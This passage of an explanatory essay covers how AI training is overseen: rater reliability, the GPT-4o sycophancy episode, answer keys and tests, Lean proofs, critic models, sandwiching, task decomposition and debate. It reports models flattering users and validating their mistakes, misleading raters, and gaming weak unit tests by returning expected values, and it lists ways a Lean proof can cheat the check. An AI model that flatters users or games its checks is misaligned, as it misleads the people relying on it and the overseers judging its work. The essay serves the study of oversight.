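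The human measurements are still good evidence that those particular models became harder to judge, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a competent developer would normally let the model read the passage. The reply from Wen's team is somewhat convincing about the reward model, since many raters do score answers without the evidence they need. It is less convincing about the model in training, which in a real pipeline usually has the document and could learn to use it. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has already happened in a commercial system trained on feedback from its users.

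### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. Users soon found the updated model too flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

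In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer account, published on 2 May, describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable replies.

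The tests before release missed the problem partly because they also relied on users' approval. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it. OpenAI's other behavioural tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the user results, and later said this was the wrong decision.

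This is the best-documented case of ratings pushing a widely used model in a bad direction, but the evidence comes from the company responsible. Neither account includes how much weight the thumbs ratings had or what happened when OpenAI removed only those ratings. Since the update also changed the model's memory of users and added fresher data, outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

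Shapira and colleagues suggest why ratings from users might be especially risky. A person who writes a prompt containing a mistake probably believes it, and may then prefer the reply that agrees. An independent rater is less likely to share the mistake. They haven't tested this conjecture, but they cite earlier research in which raters tended to favour replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness.

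The team tested publicly available reward models. To each question with a known answer, they added a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer, then generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The team then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more replies to choose from made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured endorsement, and less likely on the others.

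The experiment supports the claim that optimisation amplifies whichever tendency the reward model already has. It doesn't show that biased raters caused the tendency, because a reward model may also favour a false reply if it lacks the relevant facts. The reward models also scored the correcting replies higher on most prompts, so they did not simply reward agreement.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that a suitable penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the result of training as little as possible. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced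 sycophancy. However, the penalty applies only to prompts in which the user is wrong, so someone or something has to identify those prompts before training begins.

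## Replacing judgement with tests, proofs and answer keys

For some tasks, a program can check whether an output is right, so developers don't need a rater or a reward model. The program compares an answer with a known one, runs code against tests or checks a proof, and outputs that pass earn what researchers call a verifiable reward. Sounding confident doesn't increase the reward, because the program doesn't score tone. But people still decide what the program checks, and they can make mistakes in the answer keys, the tests and the formal statements to be proved.

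### Matching a final answer

Mathematics questions with a short answer are the simplest case. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a marked place, such as a box. A program compares that answer with the key and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program must treat equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as the same answer, or it will reject correct answers.

Training then compares several attempts at the same question. For R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and scored each one by

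advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

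An answer key checks only the final answer. Suppose a question asks whether x³ − x² − x + 1 is ever negative when x is at least −1. The correct answer is no. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a faulty proof that it is never negative, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the faulty factorisation equals −1, but the original expression equals 1. A model that wrote this proof would still earn the full reward, because its answer of "no" matches the key.

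On multiple-choice questions, a model can be rewarded for a lucky guess. A model that knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will get 55% right, and 27% of its rewarded answers will be guesses. Sound reasoning should still earn more reward over many questions, since it reaches the right answer more often, but matching the answer key on one question doesn't show that the reasoning behind that answer is sound.

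Much of mathematics has no short answer to check against an answer key. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research problems that required complete proofs. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contrasts these problems with short-answer mathematics and notes that "correctness is hard to establish without expert review". *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, says that research-level tasks with a reliable check are scarce in most open datasets and underrepresented in its own data.

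### Who writes the answer keys

Some answer keys come from textbooks and competitions, and others from the same contractors who rate replies. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe, who trains language models, describes how a friend studying mathematics and philosophy did this work for Outlier. He wrote questions with a single final answer, and the model received that answer and tried to reconstruct the reasoning. He corrected the first faulty line, and the model tried again from there, typically needing up to three or four corrections. These labels cover the reasoning that a final-answer check ignores, but they again depend on human judgement.

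Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every question and answer. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but about half of the tasks were reviews, which paid $25. Writers earned nothing for a question that the model solved quickly.

This is a second-hand account of one person's work, but the payment rule would have a side effect anywhere. A question with a wrong answer key also looks hard, because correct answers to it are marked wrong. Suppose that 5% of keys are wrong, and that a model matches 80% of the correct keys and none of the wrong ones. Wrong keys would account for 21% of the questions it fails. A developer who keeps only questions that models fail will collect wrong keys unless the reviewers catch them.

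The effect of a wrong answer key on training depends on how often the model already gives that wrong answer. If the key contains a typing error that none of the 16 attempts matches, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If the key repeats a common misconception, training rewards attempts that share it over correct ones. As with human ratings, systematic errors do more harm than random ones.

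### Running tests on code

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The reward might be 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. Unit tests reveal more about what code does than a final answer reveals about a derivation, but they cover only the inputs somebody chose. If a bug affects one input in a thousand, 20 randomly chosen tests will expose it about 2% of the time. An experienced tester would improve the odds by trying awkward cases, such as an empty file. Even a thorough set of tests may not check whether the code is secure or whether another engineer could maintain it.

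A model can also exploit weak tests, earning the reward by returning the expected values without doing the calculation. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward came from the two easiest tests, and evaluators approved more wrong programs after training than before.

Tests can also be too strict. If a test requires a function name that isn't in the instructions, it will reject correct code that uses another name. In training this penalises a good solution, and in a benchmark it makes the model look worse than it is.

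### What audits of answer keys have found

Benchmarks offer the best public evidence on the quality of answer keys and tests, because outsiders can examine them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. Professional developers screened it for unfair tests before OpenAI published it in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of 138 audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

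The 138 audited tasks were ones that models often failed, and bad tests would be more common among those, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole set. About 82 of them were flawed, or 16% of the full 500. That is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Another OpenAI audit in 2026 estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, were flawed.

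Expert authors make mistakes too. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI, with answers a program can check. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, accepted only questions that leading models had failed. Its reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if this would take more than five minutes. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse examined the text-only questions in biology and chemistry and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's organisers reviewed the same subjects and put the figure at about 18%. Even on the lower estimate, a model that answered all of these questions correctly would score about 82%, and a higher score would mean it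 had reproduced some of the mistakes.

These are high error rates for material that developers treat as ground truth, but they are not a reason to prefer ratings. Correcting an answer key fixes every later comparison with it. A developer can therefore justify using two days of an expert's time on one answer that a program will use a million times, but not on a single preference label.

### How much of the training signal a program can check

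Two technical reports from 2025 give enough detail for an estimate. One is DeepSeek's report on R1, in the expanded version it published that September. The other describes Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its training data. The table shows roughly how many prompts each used for reinforcement learning, by the source of the reward:

| Source of the reward | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 Think |
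|---|---|---|
| A program, usually with an answer key or tests | 80,000 | 83,000 |
| A reward model or AI rater | 66,000 | 21,000 |
| Direct human preferences | None reported | None |

By this count, a program could check answers to about 55% of the prompts for R1 and 80% of those for Olmo 3 Think. Both sets of checkable prompts included mathematics and code. R1's also included science and logic questions, and Olmo 3 Think's included instructions with countable requirements, such as a word limit. For the remaining prompts, mostly ordinary requests for help, a model replaced the human rater. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on pairs of answers that another of its models had judged. The Allen Institute used an AI rater and sometimes gave it a reference answer to compare against.

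The table lists no human preferences, but human taste may still have had an influence, because the judging models may have learned from human ratings earlier. Olmo 3 Think also trained on preference pairs before reinforcement learning. Its developers made these pairs by treating a strong model's reply as better than a weak model's, without asking anyone to compare the two.

Counting prompts gives only a rough measure of influence. DeepSeek's last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used the preference-based reward only in the final 400, because longer use risked teaching the model to exploit it. This suggests that programs accounted for more than 55% of the influence on R1. But for most of the checked prompts, programs test only the final answer, so the share of the model's writing that they can check is smaller. Both models are reasoning models, and their developers deliberately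 collected questions that programs can mark. The percentages describe those collections, not what people ask chatbots, which includes many requests for advice that no program can mark.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish comparable breakdowns for their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much weight human preference data has in the most widely used systems. NVIDIA's dataset of 40,000 human comparisons shows that some developers still pay for such data.

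### Checking a formal proof

Formal proof is the strictest of the three checks because it covers every step. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes a statement and then a proof in very small steps. A core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The aim, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, is to "remove expertise and persuasion from the picture". A developer can reward a model for any proof the kernel accepts, however long, without anyone reading it.

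noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on a company blog, lists the main ways to cheat in Lean. An author can write the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean accepts everything built on it. An author can also add a convenient new axiom, or use a shortcut that relies on more software than the kernel. A program can search for all three.

Checking whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant is much harder to automate. The ternary Goldbach conjecture holds that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Suppose a careless translation also requires the odd number to be divisible by 2. No such number exists, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Someone has to read the statement to notice the error. That is still far less work than checking the proof by hand, since a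 statement may take up ten lines and its proof ten thousand.

Formal proof used to be too laborious for routine use, but AI has changed this quickly. According to Quanta, Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the results were full of errors. In September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code, and experts concluded that the formalisation had worked. By November, Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups and reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way. The errors were minor and correctable, but they had passed ordinary human review.

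A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave their faulty factorisation to a version of ChatGPT and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof with the correct factors, which established the theorem even though the argument they had submitted was wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function by assuming control over four more derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs control over five more, which makes it weaker, and it uses a different infinite series. They claim only that the Lean code can't show that the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*,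 in Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI accepts its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore probably correct, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma still has to check it.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is original. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs, and its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* accepts responsibility for their correctness. noze found none of the three shortcuts in the main files. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

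### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time. The release included Lean proofs for many of the results, with more to follow.

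Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, which would be about 156 of the 372. Quanta puts the share at about a third. Readers have to rely on the written argument for the rest, and OpenAI warned that some of these results could contain problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

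Two of the most prominent results take very different work to check. One is a 199-page paper claiming that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard library of mathematics, so an expert can quickly understand it. The proof passed Lean's check, and Leech and colleagues link to a separate replication.

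The other result is a 62-page argument that no algorithm could decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, also lists this proof among those it had not independently checked. Relying on other unconfirmed results increases the risk of error. If each of the three papers had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be only a 73% chance that all three were right.

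OpenAI had to withdraw one such chain within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Accounts differ on who found the faults. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

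Infobae's 29 November article still gave the number of withdrawals as three. This is mildly encouraging, but the number includes only errors that somebody found, and it is hard to know how many of the manuscripts anyone has read closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about results without a Lean proof.

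The writing makes expert review slower. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. An unreadable proof may still be correct, but experts can't confirm it with reasonable effort. They also have more to read than before. *K2-Horizon* notes that the preprint server arXiv received 53% more submissions in 2025 than in 2022, and that submissions in the first nine months of 2026 were 30% higher than in the same months of 2025.

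AI systems can do some of this reading. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. AI reviewers can also miss errors. The same paper reports that twelve independent rounds of checks by leading models found no error in an early draft on another conjecture, but OSVerify then found one that affected three places.

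Sometimes readers don't yet have a proof to check. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework behind much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced it is correct before anyone publishes it.

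## Giving raters critiques and smaller questions

Even a committee of physicists may struggle to judge a 1,147-page proof without help. Another model could point out likely errors, or somebody could split the proof into parts short enough for one person to judge. Both are forms of scalable oversight. They are hard to test because nobody can tell whether the help made raters more accurate without a way to check the answer.

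### Sandwiching

The usual solution is to test the help on questions that the raters can't answer but somebody else can. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design, called sandwiching, in 2021. It uses a model whose ability lies between that of experts, who can do the task reliably, and non-experts, who can't do so alone. The model has much of the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it reliably. The non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied with its answers, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then grade the result. For example, people without medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model, and doctors would judge the advice. If a method keeps passing such tests, developers have some reason to trust it on questions that no expert can answer.

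Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2022. Participants first answered exam questions or timed reading questions while chatting with an assistant from the AI developer Anthropic, and then answered a different set alone:

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
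| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, but worse than the experts. They were also too sure of some wrong answers. When the combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, it was right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the reading questions.

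The team simplified the design by using existing answer keys in place of experts and not letting participants retrain the model. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. That feedback wouldn't be available for questions without known answers, but it may not have mattered much here, since accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the work.

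In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and offered a less encouraging interpretation. They suggested that participants often answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

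This strategy could produce most of the benefit. Someone who knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest gets 55% right. If they copy the model's answers to the rest, and 60% of those are right, they get 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%. These numbers are invented but close to the real results. However, this person overrules the model only on questions they could already answer, so they would add nothing if a later model could answer those questions too.

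The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, because people probably also ask more about questions they find hard. The pattern also didn't appear in the reading questions, where participants could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story. That kind of help seems more promising, since five minutes is enough to check a quotation but not to read the story.

### Critics

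A critic is a model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique describing the answer's flaws. If the critique of a contract summary is that it omits the termination clause, a rater only has to search the contract for that clause.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early critic that OpenAI trained by imitation. Labelers wrote critiques of a model's summaries, and the model learned to write similar ones. Labelers then marked which of the model's critiques were valid and helpful. The model also learned to predict these judgments, so the team could show its most promising critiques first.

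To test the critic, the team had labelers write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labelers looked for flaws, alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% with help, which is still less than half. Help also raised the average number of valid critiques per summary from 0.62 to 0.96. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques and 71% of the aided ones to be valid, so labelers don't seem to have accepted the model's suggestions indiscriminately.

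Some of the missing information may have been in the model. Saunders and colleagues compared the model's ability to tell flawed summaries from good ones with its ability to explain the flaws. Its yes-or-no judgements appeared to draw on knowledge that was missing from its critiques, and the researchers found no clear sign that this gap closed in larger models. A critic can therefore help raters with the flaws it describes but leave them unaware of others it could detect.

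A later OpenAI critic, CriticGPT, learned from ratings of its critiques. But a rater who can't find the bugs in a program will also have trouble recognising which critique found them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, partly solved this problem by having each contractor add a subtle bug to code written by ChatGPT and describe it in writing. The contractor was also supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the code, already knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention.

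OpenAI then used these rankings to train CriticGPT by RLHF. When CriticGPT reviewed new code, a search program generated 28 samples per task and chose among the critiques by

score from the reward model + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. These catch more bugs, but they also contain more trivial complaints and more "bugs" that don't exist.

The human reviewers in the comparison reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per task, but CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the planted bugs. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The result on planted bugs is better evidence of accuracy, because preferences also depend on style. However, most of CriticGPT's training data contained planted bugs, so that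 test resembled its training.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone, and they reported fewer false bugs than CriticGPT alone. But they caught only about as many real bugs as CriticGPT did by itself. They often kept or deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so their main contribution seems to have been removing false alarms, which does little to catch bugs that CriticGPT misses.

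CriticGPT also found errors in hundreds of ChatGPT training examples that raters had marked as flawless, mostly in tasks other than code. More recent critics work on much harder material. OSVerify, for example, found mistakes in OpenAI's mathematics preprints. This is impressive evidence of what a critic can do, but it doesn't show how much more accurately people judge a proof with its help.

### Giving people the doubtful cases

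A developer could also let an AI rater handle the cases it judges well and send people the rest. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies. High-quality human raters had already labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the team treated those labels as correct.

Their AI rater split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. The most common verdict became its rating, and the share of valid runs that agreed became its confidence. If 30 of 50 valid runs rated a sentence accurate, its confidence was 60%.

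People took over when confidence was 62% or lower, which happened for 280 sentences. The human figures in this table are majority votes:

| Who rated | The 280 doubtful sentences | All 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI, with people rating the doubtful sentences | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| As above, but people also saw search results and quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |

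People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on sentences where the AI's confidence was low. This is complementarity, where people and AI together do better than either alone. But Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Sending people only the low-confidence sentences also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected.

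Jain and colleagues showed separate groups of raters different parts of the AI rater's work to find out which help worked best on the doubtful sentences. One group saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it selected. When the AI's verdict was right, these raters were 79% accurate, compared with 71% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were 64% accurate, compared with 62%, which is no clear difference.

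Other raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. Their accuracy rose to 86% when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than raters without help. This over-reliance cancelled enough of the benefit that their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. Warning raters that the AI could be mistaken didn't prevent the over-reliance. Quotations may work better because they give a rater something to check without suggesting what to conclude.

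This was the only one of the nine kinds of help that clearly improved overall accuracy. Even if all nine were useless, there would be a 37% chance that at least one would appear to have an effect at the usual 5% threshold, assuming the tests were independent. A follow-up with quotations produced the 91.3% in the table, but it compared its raters with unaided people from an earlier round, and people who had taken part before could return. Practice may therefore explain some of the gain.

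A later round supports that suspicion. Individual raters without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the combined system reached 90.3% when these raters judged the doubtful sentences. Showing them quotations no longer detectably helped, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Splitting the work between people and AI still helped, but assistance that helps new raters may be useless or harmful to the same people a few weeks later.

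### Seeing the model's answer first

A developer can hide an AI rater's verdict from people, but often can't hide the answer they are supposed to judge. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read an answer and argument from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate. Half of them received a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

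GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, participants with the list 73%, and participants without it 74%, so neither group did better than someone who copied GPT-4's answers. Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. This also happened in the second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Suppose GPT-4's argument about a contract contains five true statements and one false one. Someone who looks up three of the true statements may become more confident in the conclusion, even though they haven't checked the false one.

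The experiment can't show how much seeing the answer first hurt accuracy, because everyone in the two randomised groups saw it before doing research. A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing it and also got 73% right, but the team hadn't assigned them at random. Their scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main groups, while two others got 50% and 58%.

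Ten people are too few to establish a difference, but this is what one would expect if GPT-4's answer pulled good and bad researchers towards the same result. That would matter even if average accuracy stayed the same, because majority voting can't remove mistakes that raters share.

In another experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after talking to a weaker OpenAI model. They got 71% right, while the model got 75% when asked directly. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments didn't clearly improve overall accuracy, but those who read them did better on the questions the model got wrong. This is a reason to test debate, in which models argue for opposing answers. However, the result came from an exploratory analysis, and the model got only one of each person's four questions wrong.

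Both experiments tested very simple kinds of help, and the research lists were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of the AI-written questions were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively. Recchia and colleagues accept that their results are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. An obvious improvement would be to have raters do their research and record a verdict before they see the AI's opinion. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. The freelancers did give a first estimate, but they gave it before doing any research, so they had little reason to defend it.

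### Splitting a task into parts

Some tasks are too large for one rater even with good critiques. A person who hasn't read a 500-page novel can't easily tell whether a summary of it is good. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise books in stages. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until only one summary remained. People could compare each summary with the text it was made from, so they could supervise the model without reading the whole book.

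In iterated amplification, a more general proposal, a person splits a task into parts, gives the parts to copies of a model, and combines their answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of the improved model for a larger task. For example, a model that can summarise a page helps a person summarise a chapter. After training on chapter summaries, it helps the person summarise the book.

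Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to evaluation. A model writes a summary of the whole book by any method, and assistant models help a person rate it. One assistant might summarise each chapter, and another might look for events that the book summary omitted. Developers also train these assistants on human ratings, and those ratings should be more reliable because a chapter is easier to check than a book. Developers then use the person's assisted ratings to train the reward model for book summaries. CriticGPT would be one such assistant for code.

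Both proposals assume that people can judge the parts separately, but this can fail when the task is to summarize a novel. A gardener who appears briefly in chapter 2 may turn out in chapter 30 to be the murderer. A rater who has read only chapter 2 could reasonably approve a summary that leaves the gardener out, and later stages that work only from the summaries can't put the gardener back.

Small mistakes also accumulate. If a task consists of 20 independent judgements, each 97% accurate, the chance that all 20 are right is

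0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54, or 54%.

To be 95% sure that every judgement was right, a developer would need about 99.7% accuracy on each.

Assigning several raters to each judgement can recover most of the loss if their errors are independent. With three raters and a majority vote, accuracy on each judgement rises from 97% to about 99.7%, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to about 95%. With five raters, the chance that all 20 are right is about 99.5%. This takes 60 or 100 ratings instead of 20, which may still cost less than one expert who can judge the whole task.

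Shared mistakes limit how much adding raters can help. Suppose every rater makes the same mistake on 2% of judgements, and raters make random mistakes on another 1%. Even unlimited raters couldn't raise the chance of getting all 20 judgements right above 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

How much an error in one of the smaller answers matters depends on the task. A book summary can still be useful despite a wrong detail from one chapter, while a proof may fail because of one invalid step. Sometimes the person who combines the answers will notice that two of them conflict and go back to check.

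Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raise a more basic objection in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents research whether the next, more capable model is safe. People could split that question into parts, but some parts would still require judgement. One might be how far the results of an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model apply to the next real model. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong answer could make the whole assessment wrong. More raters wouldn't necessarily help, since they may err in the same direction.

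Bowkis and colleagues concede that splitting the question is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question whether this is true of safety research. It seems plausible for the company records described earlier, where a lawyer can consider one law at a time. It is less plausible when one of the smaller questions still contains the hardest part of the original.

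Combining the answers can also require difficult judgement. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if they all rely on the same assumption, and are wrong only when it is false, that chance is 10%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods don't handle such dependence well. They propose experiments in which non-experts combine related pieces of evidence on questions that experts can answer, so researchers can measure whether a new method gives better results.

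## Debate between models before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. Each model therefore has a reason to point out the weakest part of the other's case. Debate is meant to show the judge only the part that matters. When a developer instead splits a task into parts, somebody has to judge every part, including the many that contain no mistakes.

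Suppose a rater needs to know whether a tenant has to pay to repair a leaking roof under a 300-page lease. One model, Alice, argues that the tenant pays because clause 14 makes the tenant responsible for repairs. The other, Bob, replies that clause 31 makes the landlord responsible for repairs to the structure. Alice says that the roof isn't part of the structure. Bob then quotes a definition on page 212, where "structure" means the foundations, outer walls and roof. The rater turns to page 212, finds the definition and decides for Bob.

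The judge has read one sentence instead of 300 pages, but the verdict also depends on what Alice didn't find. If a later amendment had removed the roof from the definition, Alice could have won by quoting it. The judge has to assume that she looked for such an amendment and would have quoted it if she had found one.

### What the original theorem proves

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that lying in a debate would be harder than refuting a lie. Their main theoretical result is that, with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

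Polynomial time means the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle using memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it has to run. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that must end after a limited number of moves. With 30 possible moves at each of 40 turns, there are about 10⁵⁹ ways to play. No computer could check them all in practice, but a program with unlimited time could check them one by one, reusing the same memory.

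A debate can settle whether the first player in a game can force a win by having the debaters play the game once. Alice claims that the first player can, and she plays first against Bob. If both play perfectly, Alice wins if and only if her claim is true. The judge only has to check that the moves were legal and see whether Alice won.

Working alone, the same judge could answer only questions that are quick to solve. With one adviser who supplies evidence, such as a round trip through a network, the judge can also answer questions whose answers are quick to verify. Adding an opponent lets the judge answer questions in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe contains much harder questions.

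The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power, that training has found their best strategies, that the question has a definite answer, and that the judge applies the rules without error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal work on debate treats human judgements as defining what is correct. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a judge who prefers the more fluent debater.

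### How much the judge has to read

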